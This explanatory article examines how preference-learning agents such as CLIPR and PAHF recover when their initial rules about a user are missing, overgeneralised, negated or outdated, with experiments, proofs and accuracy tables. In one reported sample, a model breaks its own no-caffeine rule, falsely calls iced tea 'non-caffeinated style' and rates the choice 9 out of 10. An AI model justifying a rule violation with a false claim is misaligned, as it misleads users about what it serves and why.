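# Recovering from wrong initial rules about a user's preferences

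## What preference rules are and how they start out wrong

Preference elicitation means finding out what a particular person wants so that a machine can act on it. The machine is usually an agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions for somebody and that these days runs on a large language model. Agents need elicitation because everyday requests leave a lot unspecified. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) give the example of a person who says "Get me something to drink with my sandwich" when the choices are iced green tea, water and coffee. Bringing any of these would satisfy the request. They call such actions *correct*, and reserve *preferred* for the one correct action that also suits the person's unspoken tastes.

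Suppose this person wants drinks cold, likes tea a little better than water, and avoids caffeine after 2 pm. The preferred action is then to serve iced green tea at noon and water at three o'clock, and never hot coffee. Tastes like these make up the person's *preference profile*, which is what the person actually wants. The agent cannot see this profile directly, so it relies on *preference rules*, which are written instructions about the person's wants, such as "Always serve drinks cold". Its *initial rules* are the ones it holds before anyone has corrected it during use.

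CLIPR, a system built by Hyk and Saisubramanian, gets its initial rules from a short interview. A language model reads about ten example requests with their possible actions, but not the answers, and looks for attributes on which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness. It asks the user about those attributes until it judges that it has enough information or runs out of questions, then writes up the conversation as a numbered list. In one interview from their user study, the person answered "Cold, always" and then "Avoid caffeine after 2 pm". The list included "Always serve drinks cold" and a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. The caffeine rule is already slightly wrong, because if the user finishes lunch at 12:30 and wants tea at 1 pm, it forbids a drink that the user's own limit allows.

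### Why write rules down at all

An agent could skip writing down preferences and reread the conversation each time. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with generative active task elicitation (GATE). In its open-ended form, a language model interviews a person for five minutes, asking questions such as what they do in their free time and why. The model then receives the full transcript with each new case it has to predict. These models predicted people's taste in articles better than models given only a user-written prompt or a set of labelled examples. They also did better on a task about validating emails, and about as well as models given a user-written prompt on a task about when it is acceptable to steal bread.

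CIPHER, the method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), learns preferences from a user's edits, without asking questions. The agent drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it. If the edits are more than trivial, the model infers a preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points", and stores that description with the context it came from. For the next document, the agent finds the most similar past contexts, merges their descriptions into one, and uses it to write the draft. Across 200 rounds on each of two writing tasks, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those from the methods Gao and colleagues compared it with.

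In those rounds, GPT-4 edited the drafts as a *simulated user*, a program (often a language model) that answers in place of a person, based on a fixed profile. GPT-4 changed every draft it was asked to edit, even those that already fitted the profile, so Gao and colleagues had it first decide whether the draft needed any change.

Each time someone in the kitchen wants a drink, a GATE agent rereads the whole interview, a CIPHER agent looks up what the person changed on similar occasions, and a CLIPR agent reads its list of rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that CLIPR was more accurate than GATE on three datasets: 83% against 64% on kitchen requests, 48% against 34% on tidying a house, and 67% against 60% on fetching objects. CIPHER's better variant came closer to CLIPR on tidying, at 44%, but CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model.

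The accuracy argument is weaker than those figures suggest, because a good transcript can be enough for a good model. On KitchenAmbig, a smaller kitchen test that Hyk and Saisubramanian wrote themselves, GATE with a simulated user got 100% of the familiar kinds of scenario right and CLIPR got 94.6%. There were only 14 such scenarios, so the gap is less than one scenario on average. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored higher, with 97.6% to GATE's 96.3%.

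For repair, though, a better reason to want rules is that they can be edited. When a misunderstanding is in a transcript, a later correction is only added to the transcript, and the model has to reconcile the two on every request. With written rules, someone can find the line about cold drinks and change it. The drawback is that a bad line applies to every drink until someone changes it.

As of late 2026, the big consumer assistants all store something like this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a regularly updated summary of the user, which the user can correct, and still offers some people an older list of separate saved memories. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the short files Claude keeps by topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Gemini accepts preferences that users type in and can also draw on Gmail,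 Photos and other apps if the user connects them, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

### Five starting states

Initial rules can fail in several ways, and each leads to a different result for the sandwich request. The table below describes the same person, who wants drinks cold, likes tea better than water, and avoids caffeine after 2 pm.

| Starting state | What the agent holds | What the person gets |
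|---|---|---|
| No rules | An empty list | Whatever the model guesses most people would want |
| Incomplete rules | "Always serve drinks cold" | Quite possibly iced green tea at 3 pm, too late for caffeine |
| Overgeneralised rules | "Always serve drinks cold"; "Never serve caffeine" | Water at noon, when tea would have been welcome |
| Negated rules | "Always serve drinks hot, never cold" | Coffee, at any hour |
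| Conflicting rules | "Always serve drinks cold"; "Always serve hot coffee with lunch" | Depends on which rule the model happens to favour |

An agent has **no rules** when its user is new or skipped the interview. It still has a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses about the user before new feedback comes in. The language model has learned what people tend to drink with sandwiches, so it might in effect start at 50% for tea, 30% for water and 20% for coffee (made-up numbers). A written rule shifts that prior a lot. "Always serve drinks cold" has no stated probability, but an agent that obeys it acts as though it were almost certain that the user wants cold drinks.

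**Incomplete rules** come from interviews that end too early or from hurried answers. Li and colleagues note that even patient users leave gaps because they have limited insight into their own preferences, find them hard to put into words, and don't foresee unusual cases. For example, a user answering a question about lunch may not think of a drink at three o'clock.

Simulated users mostly avoid this problem. The one in Hyk and Saisubramanian's standard tests was given a complete profile and told never to invent a preference and to express no strong view on anything the profile left out. People have no such profile to consult in an interview. On the same 14 familiar scenarios, GATE scored 100% with the simulated user but 69.5% with 30 human participants, and CLIPR dropped from 94.6% to 84.0%. Some of GATE's drop may be due to shorter interviews rather than human vagueness, since the humans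 got up to five questions and the simulated user got fifteen turns. Still, tests with simulated users probably understate how often initial rules have gaps.

**Overgeneralised rules** arise when the user says something true and the model applies it too broadly. Li and colleagues give the example of a reader who enjoys tennis articles. The reader might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a model that picks the wrong one will recommend the wrong things fairly consistently. Turning "No caffeine after 2 pm" into "Never serve caffeine" is the same kind of mistake, and the after-lunch rule from the user study is a mild real example.

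A **negated rule** states the opposite of what the person wants. Mishearing can produce one, since "not cold" and "cold" differ by one syllable. So can a guess from behaviour, even when nobody has said anything false. In Google's own example, from *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user doesn't care for golf and goes because their son plays. A whole list of negated rules is less likely than a single one. Hyk and Saisubramanian treat such a list as the worst outcome of a failed interview, and deliberately start CLIPR from one to see whether it recovers.

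Rules conflict when the agent cannot obey all of them at once, whether or not each one is true of the person. One obvious cause is mixing several people's preferences. AmbiK, the public dataset behind the kitchen requests, has 373 scenarios that depend on preference. Its annotators disagreed about the same kinds of item, so Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced their answers with those of one invented person. Some conflicts remained. The invented person liked both ceramic items and frying pans, and without a fixed order of priority, the rule about ceramic could have overridden the rule about pans.

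Outdated memory can lead to several of these states. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about changes to ChatGPT's memory, acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. In its example, a user asks for a dinner tip in Singapore, flies home, and later gets takeaway suggestions for Singapore. If the agent stores the new fact without removing the old one, its memory also contains a conflict.

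A model can also pick the wrong drink when its rule is right. In a sample output from Hyk and Saisubramanian, the model has a rule against caffeine after lunch but picks iced tea at 3 pm, justifying the choice by describing iced tea as "non-caffeinated style". Ordinary iced tea has caffeine in it. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's adherence to user preferences was 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% the year before, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Some of the remaining failures could be gaps in memory, but others may well be like this one, where the model had the preference stored and did not follow it.

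### Wrong from the start, or changed since

A rule can also start out correct and later become wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) follows a user called Kate over three days. On the first day, the agent asks what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. On the second day, she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke again, so she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day, the agent uses its updated memory and brings tea, but Kate has switched to coffee.

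The second day's mistake is overgeneralisation, because the rule never applied when Kate was sleepy. The agent had no way to know that. The third day's mistake comes from a real change in the user, which Liang and colleagues call preference drift. The two mistakes look alike to the agent. Both times it had a belief about Kate, saw no reason to doubt it, acted on it, and got an objection. Liang and colleagues call such an agent *confidently wrong*, meaning that it holds a false belief about the user and doubts it too little to ask.

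An agent asks a *pre-action question*, such as "Which drink do you prefer?", before it acts, and only when it notices that something is unclear. An agent with an empty list of rules has many reasons to ask, but one with the rule "Always serve drinks hot" has no doubt to resolve, so it pours hot coffee without asking. The feedback that can help this second agent is a *post-action correction*, which is whatever the user says after seeing the wrong action.

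Liang and colleagues support this with a short proof. It considers an agent that is never in doubt and a user whose preferences change at most *K* times over *T* decisions. If the agent ignores post-action corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T*, because it keeps acting on the old preference. If it updates its memory at the first mistake after each change, it makes at most about *K* mistakes, regardless of *T*. The same argument covers a rule that was wrong from the start, which can be treated as a change before the first decision. The proof makes two assumptions that are generous to the agent: that each correction reveals the right action, and that a single update then fixes the memory.

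*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) also groups preferences that an agent learned wrongly with preferences that later changed. In discussing what an agent should do differently next time, it describes agents that keep making wrong assumptions about a user's preferences, and offers evolving tastes as one possible reason. Hyk and Saisubramanian separate the two cases by assuming that preferences are stable while the agent is in use. CLIPR's repair mechanism is meant for errors made in eliciting those preferences.

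When the agent rewrites a rule, the value of past decisions as evidence depends on whether the rule was wrong from the start or became outdated. If the person never wanted hot drinks, the corrected rule should agree with every drink they have accepted gladly. If they wanted hot drinks until last week, the corrected rule will conflict with months of accepted coffee, but that conflict doesn't count against the rule. A long record can help distinguish the two cases. If the person accepts sixty hot coffees without complaint and then refuses one, that suggests a change of taste, or perhaps just a hot day. If they refuse one on the first morning, the agent has no record to consult.

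## The experiment that starts an agent with reversed rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested whether CLIPR could recover when all its initial rules about a user's preferences were wrong. They replaced the list of rules that CLIPR's interview normally produces with one in which every rule was negated, and left the rest of the system running as usual. CLIPR then worked through three sets of household requests with feedback, and they compared its accuracy with that of an agent that kept the bad list. Because only the starting list changes, the test is easiest to follow after one ordinary round.

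### One ordinary round of CLIPR

Each round begins with the interview, in which the language model bases its questions on example requests without seeing their answers. Hyk and Saisubramanian print a sample of these examples, which includes the sandwich request. In another request, a user on the couch asks for a snack when the pantry holds multigrain chips, kettle chips, an energy bar and an apple, so the model needs to ask about healthiness as well as temperature.

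The model's instructions allow at most 15 messages and require it to cover every preference relevant to the examples, including brands, company and time of day, without repeating itself. In the sample, the user wants cold drinks even with hot food, avoids caffeine after lunch, and prefers healthy snacks, adding "I do like sweet, so fruit beats chips."

The model writes a numbered list of twelve rules from this conversation. Under the fifth, the agent should prefer the least sweet snack if only indulgent ones are available. This looks like the reverse of what the user said about liking sweet things. The printed conversation is an excerpt, so an omitted answer may justify the rule. Still, a reversed rule could easily get into an otherwise sensible list this way.

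Once the list is in place, the model receives the rules and ten requests at a time. For each request, it returns the number of one action, a brief reason and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The program shuffles the actions beforehand, so a model that tends to pick the first option has no advantage.

The rules are repaired while the agent is in use. After every batch of decisions (10 on the kitchen and fetching tasks, 25 on tidying), the *intervention gate* checks whether the recent errors warrant investigating the rules. If they do, the model reads the recent decisions and their results and writes one question for the user. If it judges that the user's answer calls for a change, it writes out the whole list of rules again, including those that stay the same. The new list replaces the old one only if it passes the *verification gate*, a test on past decisions.

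Suppose the person with the sandwich has an agent that starts with "Always serve drinks hot, never cold" and "Serve caffeine after 2 pm". After the person rejects several coffees, the agent asks whether they like drinks hot or cold, and they say cold. That answer is enough to fix the first rule. The second stays reversed unless the agent infers that its other rules may be reversed too, and the prompts that Hyk and Saisubramanian publish contain nothing to suggest this.

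### What CLIPR takes for granted

CLIPR relies on three assumptions, and each makes repair easier than it would be in an ordinary kitchen.

It assumes that preferences are stable, which lets the verification gate rely on old decisions.

It also assumes that the example requests are representative of later ones. If every drink in the examples were cold, the interviewer would have no reason to ask about temperature, and the list would have no rule about it. The negated-rules test doesn't cover this case, because it reverses rules that CLIPR had already learned. The reversed rules concern the right subjects (temperature, caffeine, material) and are wrong only in what they prescribe.

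The most demanding assumption is that the agent receives the right action as feedback after every decision. In the experiments, an answer key can supply this. In real use, a person would have to tell the agent which option they would have chosen each time it served a drink or snack or put a saucepan in the wrong place. Many people would drink a hot coffee without mentioning that they wanted something else.

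Feedback that names the right action is also valuable by itself. The first version of Hyk and Saisubramanian's paper includes a baseline with answers added to the examples in its prompt. It scored 82.4% on the kitchen requests, almost the same as the 82.6% for CLIPR without repair. On fetching objects it scored 28.2% to CLIPR's 66.3%, so answers are not always a substitute for rules. Agents also don't usually receive the right answer after every mistake.

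### How the rules were reversed

Hyk and Saisubramanian made the negated list by prompting a language model to negate the rules that CLIPR had learned from an ordinary interview. The list only roughly reverses the user's true preferences, although they describe it as negating all of them. On the tidying task, CLIPR's learned rules lead to the right action less than half the time, so some of them may be mistaken, and reversing a mistaken rule can produce a correct one.

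A rule can also be reversed in more than one way. The sample list contains a rule to avoid caffeine after lunch, with a note that the morning is fine. The reversed rule could be to serve caffeine after lunch, to avoid it in the morning, or both. Hyk and Saisubramanian don't report checking how thoroughly the model reversed each rule.

In a second condition, the agent started with an empty list and had to learn everything through repair. Each condition had its own baseline without repair. The baseline for the empty list was a *zero-shot* agent, a language model that picks actions with no rules or examples. The baseline for the negated list was an agent that kept the negated rules throughout.

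The requests came from three datasets, each scored against a fixed, invented user:

| Dataset | Task | CLIPR | Zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | Kitchen requests | 83.3% | 50.3% | 33.0 points |
| Housekeep | Tidying objects away | 47.8% | 28.0% | 19.8 points |
| Mobile Manipulation | Fetching objects | 67.1% | 30.8% | 36.3 points |

These accuracies come from the revised paper and are averages over four language models. They are reference points for the test because they show how accurate an agent is after a proper interview and how accurate it is when it knows nothing about the user.

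The invented users are more orderly than real ones. The AmbiK user has 57 preferences, of which 37 depend on the options available (for example, the user picks a ceramic plate over a plastic one) and 20 depend on the request (for example, "pasta" means lasagna). The Mobile Manipulation user has a ranked list for each of seven kinds of request. For a soda, the ranking is Coke, Pepsi, Sprite, then orange soda, and the right answer is the highest-ranked one in the room.

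This layout makes negated rules very damaging. For 169 AmbiK scenarios that had no list of options, Hyk and Saisubramanian created one by placing the preferred item beside two or three others. If the preferred item is ceramic, a model that follows the rule "never ceramic" must pick one of the others, which are all wrong. An agent with no rules might guess ceramic. The negated baseline should therefore score well below zero-shot wherever the model follows its rules, though a model may not follow a rule that seems absurd.

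Claude Opus 4.6 played the simulated user that answered the agent's questions. Its instructions were to answer only what the agent asked, in one or two casual sentences, without explanations or extra detail.

Hyk and Saisubramanian are inconsistent about whether the negated-rules test used a misleading simulated user. In their appendix, they describe using a second simulated user for this test, one that contradicts the profile, changes its answer from turn to turn and never gives a true preference. In the main text, they say that the negated list came from a prompt, and they connect misleading answers with a different experiment, on the verification gate. If the contradicting user had answered the agent's questions during repair, the agent could hardly have learned the right rules from it, and a recovery would be hard to explain. More likely, an honest simulated user answered at that stage,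 or the contradicting one took part only in the initial interview. The result is evidence about repair through honest feedback only if one of these readings is right.

### What happened

CLIPR clearly beat the zero-shot agent on all three datasets when it started from an empty list, and when it started from negated rules, it also beat the agent that kept those rules on all three. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that all these gains are statistically significant, and conclude that the feedback loop provides a meaningful safety net when elicitation fails.

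This result is informative because an agent with a fully reversed list could well have asked useless questions or produced rewrites that never passed the verification gate. The empty-list result shows that repair can create rules as well as correct them.

The repair loop helped much less when the interview had gone well. In the first version of the paper, switching it on raised CLIPR's average accuracy by 2.0 points on AmbiK, 0.9 on Housekeep and 0.8 on Mobile Manipulation. Repair is therefore mostly useful when the agent starts with bad rules.

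The size of the gains is hard to establish because Hyk and Saisubramanian show the accuracies for the negated and empty starts in a bar chart, and their text reports only the direction and significance of each gain.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a gain. The revised paper uses an exact McNemar test, which compares two agents on the same requests. The test uses only the requests where one agent succeeded and the other failed, and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to give a split at least that uneven. In an invented example, repair changes the outcome of 20 requests out of 309, with 15 going from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The probability of a split at least that uneven is about 4%, so the gain is significant at the usual 5% threshold, even though it is only ten requests, or about 3 percentage points.

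The first version used an independent-samples t-test on the pooled results of all models and scenarios. That test has the same limitation. It also fits the data less well, because several models answered the same requests and a request that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others, so the results are not really independent.

### The share of the gap closed

A more informative measure compares the improvement with the improvement that was possible:

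share of the gap closed = (final accuracy − accuracy with the wrong rules left alone) ÷ (accuracy with well-elicited rules − accuracy with the wrong rules left alone)

A share of 0% means repair achieved nothing, and 100% means the agent ended up as accurate as if the interview had gone properly.

This example for AmbiK uses two real scores, 83.3% with well-elicited rules and 50.3% with no rules. Everything else is invented, including the assumption that an agent that kept its negated rules would score 20%. The full gap, from 20% to 83.3%, is then 63.3 points.

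| Final accuracy | Share of the gap closed | How the agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | Better than the negated rules, much worse than no rules |
| 50.3% | 48% | Level with an agent that has no rules |
| 65% | 71% | Better than no rules, but still wrong on about one request in three |
| 83.3% | 100% | Level with an agent that had a proper interview |

Every row improves on the uncorrected baseline, and with enough requests every improvement would be statistically significant, but only the last row shows a recovery. In the first row, the user would be better off wiping the agent's memory.

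The second row shows why beating the uncorrected baseline is a weak standard. Negated rules do so much harm that an agent could reach 50.3%, closing almost half the gap, by deleting its whole list without learning anything about the person. To tell whether the agent has learned what the person wants, its final accuracy also has to be compared with the zero-shot figure.

For the same reason, shares from different starting states are not directly comparable. An agent that starts with an empty list, at 50.3%, and reaches 65% has closed 45% of its gap. An agent that starts from negated rules and reaches 65% has closed 71%. Both serve the user equally well at the end, but the second has closed a larger share because it started lower.

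The share also depends on when accuracy is measured. If an agent scores 20% on the first 100 of 300 kitchen requests, then repairs its rules completely and scores 83.3% on the other 200, its average is 62.2%, a share of 67%. An agent that stayed at 62.2% from early on, with a third of its rules still reversed, could get the same share. Reporting accuracy separately for the final part of the run would distinguish late repair from incomplete repair. Hyk and Saisubramanian plot accuracy as it accumulates over a run for their test of misleading answers, but they report only averages for the negated start.

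A share of 100% doesn't mean that the agent knows the preference profile either. On Housekeep, an agent that recovered completely would match CLIPR's 47.8% and still put most objects in the wrong place. CLIPR's score on that task also varies widely between models. In the first version, it averaged 41.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across five models. Because that score is the reference for the share, swapping one model for another could change the Housekeep share a lot.

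### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, averages results over five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o. In it, Hyk and Saisubramanian call negated rules a substantially harder failure than an empty list, because negated rules mislead the agent. They report that CLIPR recovers from these rules but improves less than it does from an empty list.

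The revision of October 2026 uses four models and omits that comparison. According to its abstract, the approach "can recover from corrupted rules". Hyk and Saisubramanian don't mention repair in a separate abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The change of models may have altered the pattern, or the comparison may have been cut during rewriting, so the omission isn't evidence that the two starts now do equally well.

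If the first version's comparison holds, the agent that starts with negated rules improves less than the one that starts with an empty list. Assuming the negated rules make it worse than zero-shot, it also starts lower, so it finishes lower despite having more room to improve.

It's possible to put a rough limit on that finish. Suppose an agent that starts with an empty list does no better in the end than one that had a proper interview. Then the most it can gain is the difference between the well-elicited and zero-shot accuracies. If the agent with negated rules gains less than this, its final accuracy must satisfy

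final accuracy < accuracy with the negated rules + (accuracy with well-elicited rules − zero-shot accuracy)

Equivalently, the agent's final accuracy falls short of the well-elicited accuracy by more than the negated rules lowered its starting accuracy, compared with having no rules. In the first version, CLIPR with repair scored 84.6% on AmbiK and the zero-shot agent scored 50.2%, so an agent starting with no rules could gain at most 34.4 points. If the negated rules scored 20%, as in the invented case above, the agent would finish below 54.4%, hardly better than knowing nothing about the user. If the model ignored many of the negated rules and started at 45%, the limit would be 79.4%, which is compatible with a fairly good recovery.

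This argument depends on reading "improvement" as percentage points, which is the natural reading, though Hyk and Saisubramanian don't specify it. They also state the comparison for all three datasets together, and the argument applies only to those datasets where the comparison holds individually. Even so, the first version's description fits a partial recovery much better than a full one.

### A smaller kitchen, and thirty people

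Hyk and Saisubramanian repeated the test on KitchenAmbig, their own smaller dataset. It has 14 familiar scenarios and 41 unfamiliar ones, which introduce new foods, change who is present or the time of day, or move outside the kitchen. All of them draw on the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and indulgent or healthy food. According to the first version of the paper, CLIPR recovered from both an empty list of rules and a negated one, and its improvement was more stable from the empty list. Hyk and Saisubramanian say they expected this because negated rules mislead the agent.

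The repeat supports the direction of the main result, but it is a small test. The agent checked for problems after every five requests, so even a run through all 55 scenarios would give it at most eleven chances to ask a question. If it had seven reversed preferences and fixed one per question, it would need most of those chances, and it would handle many of the requests before fixing the last preference.

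KitchenAmbig is also easier for an agent with no rules. In the first version's figures, zero-shot accuracy was 52.9% on the familiar scenarios and 78.0% on the 41 unfamiliar ones, where CLIPR with repair scored 97.6%. An agent that only discarded its negated rules would therefore be right on about four in five of the unfamiliar scenarios.

The study with 30 people used the same scenarios, but none of them faced an agent with negated rules. The participants, aged 18 to 30, each tried CLIPR with repair, GATE and CIPHER in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions.

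| Scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over both other methods was statistically significant on the familiar scenarios, but only its lead over CIPHER was significant on the unfamiliar ones. Participants also rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that 93.8% of participants agreed that the rules CLIPR had learned represented their true preferences, although that figure cannot be a simple share of 30 people, since 28 of 30 is 93.3%.

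If nearly everyone recognised themselves in their rules, then a cooperative interview rarely produces a completely reversed list. Results varied a lot between participants, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points on the familiar scenarios, so CLIPR evidently served some people much worse than others. The study doesn't separate the effect of the interview from the effect of later repair, so it can't show how well CLIPR recovered when an interview went badly.

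People might do better or worse than the simulated user at correcting a reversed list. They may give up on an agent that brings hot coffee five times in a row. But if the agent asks whether they prefer drinks hot or cold, a person who has noticed the pattern might reply that it has been getting everything backwards, which could fix a dozen rules at once. The simulated user would say only "cold", because it is told to answer just the question.

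## How the agent notices that its rules are wrong

An agent that follows the rule "Always serve drinks hot" will judge every hot coffee it brings to be right, even when the user can see at once that something is wrong. To start repairing the rule, the agent needs evidence from outside its own list of rules. In PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), built by Liang and colleagues, this evidence is any correction from the user. CLIPR instead looks for a batch of decisions that went unusually badly compared with its past ones.

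### Why doubt is a poor alarm

Asking when uncertain is sensible if the agent's doubts are roughly accurate. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), which reuses PAHF's test tasks, penalizes its agent 0.08 for a clarifying question and 0.15 for a correction after the action. Suppose a wrong action also loses 1 in value (an invented figure) and a question always reveals the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the agent would otherwise act wrongly, asking is worthwhile when *p* × 1.15 is more than 0.08, or when *p* is above about 7%.

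The agent has to estimate *p*, the chance of a mistake, itself, and a confidently wrong agent estimates it far too low. Reducing the penalty for asking a question hardly helps. If the agent puts *p* at 0.1%, the penalty would have to fall from 0.08 to about 0.0011 before it asked anything.

A confidence score also isn't a reliable way for the agent to notice that its rules are wrong. At best, the score reflects how well an action follows the rules, so it can be high even when the rules misrepresent the user's preferences. It may not reflect even that. When CLIPR's model broke its own caffeine rule by choosing iced tea at 3 pm, it rated its confidence in that choice at 9 out of 10.

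An agent might still doubt a rule because of something else the user says. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) in total. They then asked whether the user still cycled, requested a bike maintenance plan as if the user still rode daily, and requested a commute plan without any hint.

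The best model got 55.2% of these questions right. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later ones may do better. Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to act on it. Their scenarios involve beliefs that became outdated, but an agent with a rule that was wrong from the start faces much the same task. For example, it has to connect a passing remark about making iced coffee at home with a rule about hot drinks.

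### How PAHF uses corrections

PAHF keeps short notes about each user, such as "Avery's preferred drink is herbal tea". When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the few notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene. If these don't settle the choice, it asks one question and stores the answer before it acts. If it then acts wrongly, the user corrects it. A language model checks whether the correction contains personal information. If it does, the agent merges that information into the most similar note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

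The last step works no matter how sure the agent was. Even if it had no doubt that Avery preferred herbal tea, it changes the note when Avery says "now I prefer coffee".

Under PAHF's instructions, a note about a user's preference can keep the agent from asking about it. The agent must ask when a request involves a subjective preference, such as a "favorite" drink. But in one of the worked examples that follow, a user asks for their favourite drink and the agent brings Coke without asking, because it has a note that Coke is the favourite, which is good behaviour if the note is right.

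### Why mistakes pile up without corrections

Liang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that an agent without doubts needs corrections. They consider a user who wants tea before round τ and coffee from that round on, where τ is equally likely to be any of the *T* rounds. The user's requests look the same before and after the change.

1. The agent is never in doubt, so it never asks, and it ignores corrections. Nothing it learns depends on τ, so its choices can't depend on τ either.
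2. If it serves coffee in round *t*, it is wrong whenever the change is still to come, which is the case for *T* − *t* of the *T* possible values of τ. If it serves tea, it is wrong whenever the change has already happened, which is the case for *t* of them.
3. Whichever drink it serves, its chance of a mistake in round *t* is therefore at least the smaller of *t* and *T* − *t*, divided by *T*.
4. Adding this up over all the rounds gives about *T*/4 expected mistakes.

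The agent therefore makes at least 25 mistakes on average in 100 rounds, and at least 250 in 1,000. It can reach this minimum only by serving tea for the first half and coffee for the second. If it serves tea throughout, it averages about twice as many mistakes.

An agent that uses corrections serves tea only once too often after a change, which gives the limit of *K* mistakes for *K* changes.

If an interview reverses a user's choice between two drinks 5% of the time, and the agent can't tell when this has happened, the agent should still obey its rule because it is right for 95 users in 100. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent will make an average of 50 mistakes per user, but all of them will affect the five users whose rules are reversed, who will get the wrong drink every round.

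### What the proof takes for granted

The limit of *K* mistakes assumes that one correction is enough to fix the agent's memory. That is reasonable for one reversed preference, but a complaint about hot coffee doesn't fix a reversed rule about snacks. If each correction repairs only one of *d* preferences, the limit becomes *dK*. It still doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but for the AmbiK user, with 57 preferences, a fully reversed list could lead to 57 mistakes. The limit also assumes that the user corrects mistakes when they happen, but many real users stay silent.

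The other important assumption is that the agent is never in doubt. An agent that knew a change was coming but not when would be very unsure by the middle of the run, when tea and coffee would each be wrong about half the time. Such a round is ambiguous under Liang and colleagues' own definition, so the agent could ask. Their result therefore applies to agents that don't consider that they might be wrong.

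This suggests a remedy that the proposition leaves out, which is for the agent to ask at fixed intervals, however confident it is. Asking once every 50 rounds would mean 20 questions in 1,000 rounds, and if the user answered truthfully, the agent would make fewer than 50 mistakes after each change. That is much slower than learning from the first correction, but it would work with a user who never complains but does answer questions.

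### The combined bound

Pre-action questions do help when the agent knows that it lacks information. Liang and colleagues combine the two kinds of feedback in one bound on the expected number of mistakes:

expected mistakes = O(*K* + γ*Tm*^(−*k*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *K* | The most times the user's preferences change, counting a wrong start as one change |
| *T* | The number of rounds |
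| γ | The fraction of rounds that are ambiguous, meaning that even the agent's best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong |
| *m* | The number of possible answers to each question |
| *k* | The number of questions the agent may ask in an ambiguous round |
| O(…) | At most a constant multiple of what is in the brackets |

The first term counts mistakes from confident false beliefs, one per change. The second counts mistakes in the γ*T* ambiguous rounds. This second term assumes that users answer truthfully and that the agent can always find a well-balanced question, one for which any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/*m* of what it was. With four possible answers per question, one question cuts that probability to at most a quarter, and two cut it to at most a sixteenth.

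Suppose 200 of 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, the user's preference changes three times, and each question has four possible answers. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes with one question per ambiguous round, and 15.5 with two. Five questions reduce it to about 3.2, but the agent would then ask up to 1,000 questions in total. Liang and colleagues point out that if *k* grows with the logarithm of *T*, the bound shrinks to O(*K* + γ), but they don't include a penalty for asking. In their experiments they allow only one question per task, to reflect the friction that questions cause in real use.

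For a confidently wrong agent, γ is zero and the second term disappears. Raising *k* from one to five then has no effect, because the agent never asks its first question.

### What happened when every user changed

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household requests from 40 simulated users and on online shopping for 20. In their main runs, GPT-4o played both the agent and the users. Each household user made 30 requests per phase, and each shopper made 45. The experiment had four phases:

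1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from feedback, going through the same requests several times.
2. It handles new requests from the same users without feedback.
3. Every user gets a new set of preferences, and the agent goes through the requests from phase 1 again, with feedback.
4. It handles new requests without feedback, scored against the new preferences.

The agent therefore begins phase 3 with a memory that is wrong about its current users, much as CLIPR did when it started from a negated list. The household tasks are most like CLIPR's case because the new preferences systematically invert the old ones. Alex used to want herbal tea when drowsy, to help with rest, and now wants an energy drink to stay alert. A preference for storing things on high shelves for hygiene becomes a preference for low shelves for easy access. In the shopping tasks, the researchers reshuffled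 which product features each user liked and disliked, so some old notes could still be right.

This table shows the percentage of requests that each agent got right in the two test phases:

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory with pre-action questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
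| Memory with post-action corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF, with both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

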